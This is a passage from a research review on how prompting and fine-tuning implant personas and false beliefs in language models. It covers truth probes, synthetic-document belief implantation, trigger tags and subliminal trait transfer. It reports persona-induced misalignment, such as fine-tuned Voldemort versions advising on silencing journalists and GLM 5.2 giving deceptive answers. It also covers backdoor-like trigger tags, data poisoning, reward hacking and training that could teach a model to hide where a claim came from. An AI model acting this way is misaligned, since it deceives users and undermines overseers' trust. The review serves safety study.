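Six facts are enough only for a very famous person. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas. On average, the model took on the right identity in 10% of its answers after six facts and in 50% after 32. The final rate was 80% to 100% for famous people and zero for obscure ones. Five of the 15 personas were generic types, such as a 1930s radio engineer, which may have lowered the average.

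The persona matters as much as the model. Betley and colleagues also built a dataset on the Terminator films, in which the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector later. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, but a single Terminator example set in 1984 made about 44% of its answers evil, while 32 examples made only about 30% of Llama's answers evil.

Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names in the prompt and found essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on the same examples does change it. They suggest that a prompt can only bring out a coherent character that is common in the pretraining data. This explanation is incomplete, because the model must already be able to produce the persona if fine-tuning brings it out. The strength of the evidence for a character may matter more. A few biographical facts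 rule out nearly everyone but one person, whereas an old bird name could also come from a modern speaker with an old book. Fine-tuning can make many passes over such weak evidence.

### Log-odds and the belief-state account

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues give a formula for how quickly examples bring out a persona. Suppose a model can answer either as a persona $c$ or in its usual way, $c'$. The odds of $c$ are its probability divided by the probability of $c'$, and by Bayes' rule the examples $x$ multiply those odds:

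$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If all examples were equally strong, independent evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to their number, $N$. In practice, later examples add less than earlier ones, so the formula uses a power of $N$ below 1:

$$\log o(c \mid x) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

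Here $b$ is the log-odds before any examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly later examples lose value. The last term accounts for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector, scaled by $m$, to the model's internal activations. Log-odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

The curve without steering uses the made-up values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With nine examples, the log-odds are $-6 + 2\sqrt{9} = 0$, which is a probability of 50%. The last two columns show the same prompts after fine-tuning has raised the starting log-odds by 2.

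| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the persona, % | Log-odds after fine-tuning | Probability after fine-tuning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2 | −4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8 | −2 | 11.9 |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 50.0 | 2 | 88.1 |
| 16 | 2 | 88.1 | 4 | 98.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 98.2 | 6 | 99.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the first four examples raise the probability by about 12 points and the next 12 raise it by 76. A steady accumulation of evidence can therefore look like a sudden change of character. The crossing point is at

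$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is $3^2 = 9$ examples before fine-tuning and $2^2 = 4$ after it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The examples were user and assistant turns in which the assistant said whether it would make a given statement. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answer probabilities.

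They did not study fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues added it to the account as a change in the prior, the log-odds before the model reads any examples:

$$\log o = b + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The basic formula fitted Llama's identity curve for the Hitler facts well, but many processes produce an S-shaped curve, so the fit is weak evidence for a shared belief state. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a model by different amounts and check whether each amount shifts the whole prompt curve by a constant on the log-odds scale. Berczi and colleagues plan to do a joint fit of this kind.

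The bird names and the other failed datasets don't refute the account, because it doesn't specify how large a shift the same examples should produce through prompting or through fine-tuning. For the same reason, though, it can't be used to predict the result of fine-tuning from the result of prompting.

### Counter-evidence

If fine-tuning changes the prior, a model trained for longer should need more evidence to reverse the change. To test this, Berczi and colleagues gave their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models ordinary assistant answers in the prompt, such as a reply that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two epochs of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five.

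This is less surprising on a log-odds scale. An identity rate of 71% corresponds to log-odds of 0.9, and 99% corresponds to 4.6. Although the two rates are only 28 percentage points apart, the counter-evidence therefore had to shift the log-odds about five times as far from 99% as from 71% to make the persona and the assistant equally likely. The result would also fit any other theory in which longer training makes a behavior harder to reverse.

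Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a related pattern within fine-tuning. They plotted how often a persona appeared in the training domain against how often it appeared elsewhere, using a probit scale, which stretches values near 0% and 100% much as log-odds do. The points fell near one straight line, even across Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, and changing the training time or learning rate mostly moved a model along this line. We would expect this if training shifts a single underlying quantity. However, for unsafe behavior, training only the later layers gave a shallower line, so personas that are equally strong in the training domain can spread to other domains by different amounts.

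One detail of the counter-evidence test fits the account badly. In the models trained for one or two epochs, the first four to eight ordinary assistant answers made the Hitler persona more likely. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and brought out the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it.

Two other papers describe the same problem. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that any constant feature of the training data, such as a fixed system prompt or formatting token, can make a model learn a behavior only when that feature is present. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports that models trained to have a particular character expressed it at least 30 points less often when the conversation format changed.

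### Trigger tags

A trigger tag is a marker that a model has learned to associate with one behavior. Berczi and colleagues created one inside a prompt that mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, putting start and end tags around only the Hitler facts. When the test question had the tags, Llama identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Without them, its answers stayed closer to those of the ordinary assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern, so the tags controlled which persona appeared.

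Berczi and colleagues also trained this association into GPT-4.1, using the 90 tagged facts and the model's own ordinary answers. The trained model identified as Hitler in 60% of its answers to tagged questions. This rate fell to zero when the prompt included tagged counter-evidence, but rose to 72% when the counter-evidence was untagged. They conclude that the model has separate beliefs about its persona for tagged and untagged text.

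The fall to zero supports this, but if the two beliefs were fully separate, untagged counter-evidence would have left the rate for tagged questions at 60% instead of raising it to 72%. The rise may be noise, since a 12-point difference is less than two standard errors if each condition had the usual 100 answers. If it is real, a likely cause is that a tagged question stands out in a prompt full of untagged assistant answers, much as it does in the mixed prompts.

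### Speaking as the character or describing it

One reader of the post tried to reproduce the prompt experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and got a different result. The reader put 15 questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:", in a single user message and ended with a new question. The model didn't speak as Hitler in either of the two replies the reader quoted. One began, "It seems like you're trying to piece together a profile", and said the question about gender roles was hard to answer without more context. The other said the person described probably held traditional views. The reader suspected that the original effect was a kind of implicit instruction following.

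Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing. Models recognize that the user wants a particular persona and try to infer it from the examples, so in-context personas are "largely role-play". In their early results, some answers showed awareness of the imitation, in either the first or the third person, and others showed none. They still think prompting and fine-tuning bring out the same kind of persona, and that the difference may be whether the model treats it as a role.

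The layout could explain part of the disagreement. Berczi and colleagues put the facts in the context, but their post doesn't specify which roles they used. Sturgeon and colleagues, who followed their method, left the system prompt empty and gave the facts as question-and-answer pairs in chat format. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Berczi and colleagues used user and assistant turns. In that layout, the model appears to have already said that it was born in Austria, whereas in the reader's layout it reads someone else's answers.

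The reader's prompt also ended with the question and had no empty "A:" for the model to fill in. In the experiments on bad advice, Liu and colleagues got high rates of misaligned answers from a single user message that ended with an open slot, so the missing slot may matter as much as the missing turns. Two quoted replies also don't show how often the model stayed out of character. A test could separate these explanations by collecting a few hundred answers for each of three layouts, with the same facts given as turns, as a user message with an open slot, and as a user message without one.

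Fine-tuning, like prompting, can lead a model to role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on in-character answers also changed what a model said far more than it changed what truth probes read from its activations. The next section explains how these probes work.

### How deep the persona goes

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 tests for comparing personas beyond what a model calls itself. Its depth score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model presents itself as the character, including when someone asks it to step out of any role. Its value drift score measures how far the persona moves the model toward harmful or misaligned answers. The table shows GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels.

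| How GPT-4.1 received the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with trigger tags, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning without tags | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The identity a model claims is a poor guide to the rest of its behavior. The first four versions all introduced themselves as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with 32 examples refused and the other three gave advice.

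Berczi and colleagues conclude that, on models that accept personas readily, a two-sentence system prompt can produce a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning does. The comparison isn't data-matched, because the system prompt names the character and tells the model how to behave, whereas the examples are biographical facts. Removing the instruction and leaving only the name lowers value drift from 0.64 to 0.18, well below the 0.41 for fine-tuning without tags. Adding the same instruction to the 32 examples and to the fine-tuned model would make the comparison fairer.

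Sturgeon and colleagues come closer to that test. They rated how well Llama 3.3 70B's answers to open questions fitted each of their historical characters, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 30.4 with 32 facts in the prompt, 59.0 with a detailed system prompt, and 86.8 with both the system prompt and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. Fine-tuning therefore added 27.8 points to the score with the system prompt alone, although it also gave the model far more text to learn from.

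The Voldemort scores held up in two checks. Four versions of the system prompt that kept the instruction gave depths of 0.91 to 0.99 and value drifts of 0.56 to 0.66, and a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the depth scores by at most 0.01. But these scores come from 32 samples per measure, and most of the other combinations of model, persona and method had only eight. The error margins also exclude variation between training runs, so another fine-tuned Voldemort might score differently. The wording of the test questions also affected the results. When one test used a less leading question, the rate at which Voldemort explained away his knowledge of modern things fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

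The result doesn't extend to every model. A system prompt gave a depth of 0.96 in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and in-context examples had almost no effect on Claude. Claude rarely refused the identity questions and mostly kept speaking as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character training is the reason, but they didn't test this.

Even a system prompt that describes no character can change a model's behavior. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a follow-up to Personascope, GLM 5.2 gave deceptive answers 69% of the time with an empty system prompt and 43% of the time with one containing only the date. Sturgeon and colleagues left the system prompt empty for in-context examples but filled it for a fine-tuned model, so their two conditions differed in more than the persona.

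A reader of the Personascope post doubted that a system prompt could match fine-tuning, citing a 2025 paper that found a large gap between the two on adversarial prompts. The reader wondered whether larger models follow system prompts better. Personascope tries to break the persona, but mostly with short challenges, and its longest conversation has nine turns. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long dialogues and found that they gradually lost their assigned personas and returned to their default behavior. A persona that scores 0.99 in a short test may therefore not last through a long conversation.

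## False claims that a model repeats or believes

A model that speaks as Charles Darwin will say that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the model is reciting what Darwin would have said or now treats the claim as true. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining the model's internal activations and checking whether it maintains the claim later. By these measures, brief fine-tuning can leave a model's beliefs almost unchanged, and a model can learn to treat a claim in its prompt much like its own knowledge.

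### Truth probes and tests of belief

A truth probe is a linear classifier that reads from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. To build one, researchers give the model statements whose truth they know and record the activation vector $h$ at the last token of each. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Raw scores differ between models and between layers, so for comparisons they rescale them:

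$$c = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}.$$

The bars mark averages over statements known to be true or false, so a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. If falsehoods average −3 and truths average 3 before rescaling, a claim that moves from −3 to −2.7 rises by 0.05 on this scale.

A probe picks up whatever separates its two training sets, which could be truth, plausibility, or how likely the sentence is to appear in text. Behavioral tests are a useful second source of evidence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised a set of these tests in *Believe It or Not*, and Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two for their personas. In the challenge test, the experimenter writes the false claim into the assistant's turn, as if the model had said it, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The defense rate is the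 share of replies in which the model stands by the claim. In the other test, the experimenter asks a question whose answer depends on the claim and counts how often the model reasons from it.

### What Darwin believed and what he didn't

Sturgeon and colleagues used historical people because their beliefs are fairly well known and the model knows the modern facts. For each of 15 personas, they generated 120 falsehoods that the person would have believed and 120 on matched topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first set includes the claim that the aether transmits light, and the second includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since all the claims are false, a difference between the two sets should reflect the persona rather than whether the claims are true.

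They gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona in four ways. Character training, the heaviest, starts from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers that fit this account over its own, then trains on the character's descriptions of itself. The last column of the table gives the gap

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}},$$

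where $\Delta$ is the change in the raw probe score from the model without a persona.

| Method | Training | In the prompt at test time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | Description of the persona | 0.86 |
| In-context examples | None | 32 biographical facts, empty system prompt | 0.46 |
| Persona fine-tuning | 300 in-character answers, three epochs | Description of the persona | 0.93 |
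| Character training | Preferred answers, then self-descriptions | Description of the persona | 0.56 |

The gap can be positive even if the model hasn't begun to represent the aether as real. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of believed falsehoods by 0.91, rejected falsehoods by 1.88 and simple truths by 2.38. The gap there is positive because the believed falsehoods fell less than the rejected ones. Layer 30 is also unreliable for this comparison, because the probe was trained on plain text and does no better than chance there on statements in chat format. The gaps in the table come from layer 56, where the probe does work on chat-format statements. At that layer, too, the scores of believed falsehoods stayed close to those of rejected ones in absolute terms.

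The fine-tuned model still had the persona's description in its prompt during the test. The description alone produced a gap of 0.86, so fine-tuning added at most about 0.07, which is close to the standard error of the fine-tuned figure (0.06). The table therefore can't show that training on 300 answers changed the gap beyond the prompt's effect.

Part of the in-context gap remains when the facts in context aren't about the persona. The gap at layer 30 was 0.88 with 32 facts about the persona, 0.67 with 32 facts drawn from the other 14 personas, and about 0.33 with encyclopedia facts. On Qwen 3 8B, however, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

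Sturgeon and colleagues put each probed statement in a user turn, which could also have affected the results, because a model may represent a claim differently when it appears to be its own. To check this, they rescored the statements in an assistant turn, as Slocum's team does, and report no significant change. This is the right control, but they give no figures for it.

### Training that moves more than the words

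On the rescaled measure, persona fine-tuning raised the score for false claims that the person believed by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. True claims that the person also accepted scored 0.86. Sturgeon and colleagues compared this result with models that became emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise toward "true" | False claims defended, % | False claims used in later reasoning, % |
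|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

(The 0.12 is less certain than the other two values in its column, because the paper also reports the same number as a gap between two kinds of falsehood at layer 30.)

When a user challenged the fine-tuned Darwin model about the aether, it backed down but stayed in character, saying "I confess I am no physicist". Its persona description calls Darwin modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, which may have made it quicker to back down. But modesty can't explain the whole result, because across the 15 personas, the fine-tuned models defended true claims from their persona's era 64.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for falsehoods the person would have rejected.

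The 0.05 and 0.28 figures are hard to compare directly because they cover different claims. The 0.28 is the average rise for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, the two categories out of 13 that changed most. The average rise was about 0.11 across all 13 categories and 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. Yet the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary factual errors, so a high defense rate can come from a general unwillingness to back down. That unwillingness doesn't fully explain the results, since the misaligned Llama model defended 56% of its falsehoods and 35% of true statements.

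The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. With the same settings and 7,049 examples each, training on answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace raised her era's falsehoods by 0.17, while training on bad medical advice raised the atrocity claims by 0.44. The defense rates were 3.3% and 45.8%, respectively. The exact values shouldn't be relied on much, because this control used only one character and the same amount of bad advice had produced a rise of 0.28 in the main test.

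The claims in the training text are a more likely explanation. Bad medical advice consists largely of false claims stated as fact. The persona answers were responses to general questions, such as whether people can change, and few would have stated a discredited theory. However, false statements aren't necessary for the effect. Qwen 2.5 14B also represented atrocity denial as more true after training on insecure code, which makes no claims about history. The increase was 0.23, compared with 0.41 after training on bad medical advice.

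### Documents that treat a claim as true

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers about a claim, all set in a world where the claim is true. A second model then trains on them as it would on ordinary web text. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, one at a time, on Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

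For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best one for each claim. Both methods led the model to use the claims in related tasks. For example, a model that has absorbed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into code for a smart oven.

When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The models trained on documents sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Extra reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, at least up to 1,200 tokens.

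How well a claim held depended on how plausible it was initially. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text. To look for hidden signs of disbelief, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to find any direction in the activations that separated the false claims from the true ones, and tested each probe on a claim it had not seen.

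| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe separate it from true claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
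| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Even if a probe can separate a claim from others, the model may not disbelieve it. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than web text does, and the probe may have relied on such quirks.

This comparison is far from data-matched, since it sets one system prompt against 20 million tokens. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the least plausible claims kept rising as documents were added beyond that. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the model was asked direct questions, but much worse when it had to reason from the claim. A prompt with 20 earlier turns, eight of them about the claim, was also less effective than training on the documents.

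In a side experiment, Slocum and colleagues replaced the training documents with conversations between a user and an assistant. When they computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, the model believed the false claims less strongly than after training on documents. When they also included the user's messages in the loss, belief was about as strong as with documents. Excluding the user's messages from the loss therefore caused the drop, and the chat format alone did not visibly weaken belief.

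Even a claim that survives all of these tests may not shape what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task) as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then endorsed this view, including in debate. Next, they taught the model to hack through reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models not trained on the documents. Using a system prompt with a similar message during the same reinforcement learning kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack.

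In this case the prompt had a deeper effect than the documents, but the prompt was present every time the model hacked and the documents were not. Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can add a link between ideas more easily than they can break one. They also trained the model on documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model lacked. With that training, learning to hack shifted the model's ethical answers toward that kind of judgment. They tested only one model, on one set of coding problems.

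### When a prompt moves the probe

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, ordinary truth probes classified most claims from the prompts as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. This seems to contradict the persona experiments, where probes still classified the falsehoods as false after prompting. But the prompts were very different. Slocum's team used each prompt to argue for one specific claim, whereas a persona description never mentions the falsehoods being tested, such as the existence of the aether. They also trained their probes differently, on multiple-choice questions in chat format. No one has yet tested both kinds of prompt with the same probe.

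*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* makes a positive reading harder to interpret. The researchers built a probe for Gemma 3 27B that still worked when a user told the model to give the opposite of every real answer. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. By the end, the probe classified the factual answers about chakras as false, and the model's accuracy on those questions had fallen from 77.8% to zero, though it was still 95% on general science questions. The probe's readings changed much less after a science-fiction story that the assistant had supposedly written at the user's request.

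A probe can therefore classify a claim as true when the claim belongs to the role the model is playing. This may be why Slocum's probes classified prompted claims as true even though the model abandoned those claims in debate. If context changed the model's representation of a claim, more context could change it back.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

In all of these experiments, the claim reached the model either through its weights or through its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, combined the two methods. They placed a false claim between special tags in the system message, followed it with a document that assumed the claim was true, and trained the model on the document only. They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on about 500,000 such documents covering 1,025 claims, along with ordinary conversations in which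 the tags were missing, empty or irrelevant. At test time, they put a new claim between the tags, so the trained model could get that claim only from its prompt.

An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Some of this gain came from the model naming the prompt less often, not from it accepting more claims. In a separate test, the original model went along with 30% of the claims but did so without naming the source in only 8% of cases. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of claims, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

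The push-back test avoids this problem because it scores the model's final conclusion. The user first says that reliable sources contradict the claim, then reports having checked them and demands a correction. The original model stood by the claim after both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt, raised the trained model's rate to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this reward could also teach a model to hide where a claim came from.

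They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the model's middle layers into words. Just after a false claim, the top ten words per layer included an average of 0.53 words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" in the original model. The average in the trained model was 0.013, about the same as for true claims. This is weaker evidence of belief than it appears, because before the extra reinforcement learning, the lens reading for a claim did not predict whether the model would defend it. Training had also made the model less likely to register falsehoods in the system message when they were outside the tags.

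For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim. These models stuck to their claims better than the prompted model did under push-back and on questions that assumed the truth. The prompted model came close on questions that only required reasoning from the claim, and fell furthest behind on blatant falsehoods and on events after its training data ended. It had read about 50 times as many documents as any of the 25 models, but none about the claim being tested.

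Whether a model's weights changed is a poor guide to how firmly it holds a false claim. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers barely changed its truth probe's readings, while Qwen3-8B often defended claims that appeared only in its prompt. These studies used different models, claims and challenges, so the comparison is rough, but the content, variety and amount of the training text may matter more than whether the claim is in the weights or the prompt.

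## Fine-tuning under one system prompt and testing under another

A model trained on lists of numbers can come to prefer owls if the model that wrote the lists preferred owls. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. The new preference often disappears when the system prompt differs from the one used in training, so testing under a different prompt can make it look as if fine-tuning had no effect. Other trained behaviors carry over to every prompt, and a recent theory offers a possible explanation for the difference.

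### Number lists from a model that likes owls

In the usual experiment, a teacher model has a system prompt such as "You love owls" and continues short sequences of numbers. The researchers discard answers that contain anything but numbers. A student, normally a fresh copy of the same model, then trains on the sequences without the teacher's system prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the original experiment named owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did.

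Cloud and colleagues also gave a model the lists as in-context examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that neither this nor asking another language model to judge the lists revealed the trait. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers can do no better than chance at identifying which trait they go with.

This control is hard to match to the training data. A typical training set has 10,000 sequences, each containing a request and answer that together take up roughly 100 tokens. The full set is therefore about a million tokens, several times the context window of Qwen2.5-7B.

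The lists do contain enough information to identify the animal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) kept the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and trained only a soft prompt to predict the numbers. The soft prompt was a series of 128 adjustable input vectors that replaced the system prompt. They then had the model put the soft prompt into words, and the resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A prompt can therefore encode the preference, but the model doesn't work it out by reading the lists.

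A much shorter prompt can also link numbers to animals. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B "You love the number 23", and its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. They chose 23 because it became more likely when the model was about to name a cat. This shows that such links exist before any student is trained, though the prompt differs from the text students train on.

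### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step on a fine-tuned teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher if both started from the same weights. A simplified version uses squared error. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, with $\delta$ small. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, and one step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

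$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training questions are about. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix $J'$ is different, and the product can have either sign.

This proof doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because the two have the same weights and $\delta$ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and training shifts the student's in nearly the same one. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Such a direction affects the choice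 of numbers differently in different models. Pushing OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote when it had that trait.

A shared starting point for teacher and student helps a lot but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia base models as teachers and students. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

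| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs, % | Median gain in those runs, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |

In every row, successes were far more common than expected by chance. Transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo models, in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

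### A different system prompt at test

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (June 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using one of three system prompts. The first was the model's default, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The second named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and the third was empty. The table gives the percentage of answers that named a wolf, for LoRA additions of rank 32.

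| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The rates are best compared within each column, because the test prompt itself affects how often the model names wolves. Students trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves 19.9% of the time under the ChatGPT prompt, compared with an overall baseline of 8.9%. Most of that difference probably comes from the ChatGPT prompt rather than partial transfer, since students trained with the empty prompt reached almost the same rate in that test.

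Nief and colleagues traced the effect to particular tokens. When they applied the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference for cats or eagles returned. Applying it everywhere except at that word removed the preference. The name "Qwen" thus works much like an unintended trigger tag. In students trained with an empty system prompt, the chat template's tokens served the same function, and training without a template removed the effect.

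The wording of the prompt also changed how strong the effect was. The wolf rate was 74.4% with "Claude" in place of "Qwen", but only 13.2% with "You are helpful." Hu and colleagues found that adding extra tokens to the student's system prompt strengthened subliminal learning, even in models that otherwise showed none.

Moving the text to another role also weakened the preference. When the Qwen text was in the system message during training but at the start of the user message at test, the wolf rate was 30.6% instead of 50.4%. When the text was in the user message during training and in the system message at test, the rate was 9.5%. Role labels can change a model's answers without any training, but here the model had also learned its preference with the text in one role.

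### Replies on LoRA, paraphrases and related traits

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, and vanished under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues had also seen it only with low-rank training.

Later experiments contradict this conclusion. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a LessWrong post, points out that earlier comparisons used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks needed a higher one. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, models trained at low ranks learned the preference from 10,000 sequences. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more varied data, and full fine-tuning came close to LoRA only as its data grew toward a million sequences. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times never worked as well as two passes over 25,800 different ones.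 Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by fully fine-tuning Pythia.

These replies concern the training method, so the finding about system prompts still stands. A separate team, Schrodi and colleagues, also found that traits disappear when the system prompts differ, according to *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

However, a preference may be weaker under a new prompt rather than absent. In one full fine-tuning run described in the LessWrong post, the model almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand updates, but the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily from the start. Nief and colleagues counted written answers, and counting them can miss such a change.

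The effect also depends on the model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Qwen was the most affected of three models and Ministral was largely unaffected.

Paraphrases can carry a preference, as numbers can. Gisler and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not significant.

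They then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favorite animal, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. Students still gained 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, so the wording influenced the preference more than the meaning. Paraphrasing is a mechanical task, though, and the insults alone did not make students of a neutral teacher like the animals less. A text that changed the student's opinion might counteract the effect.

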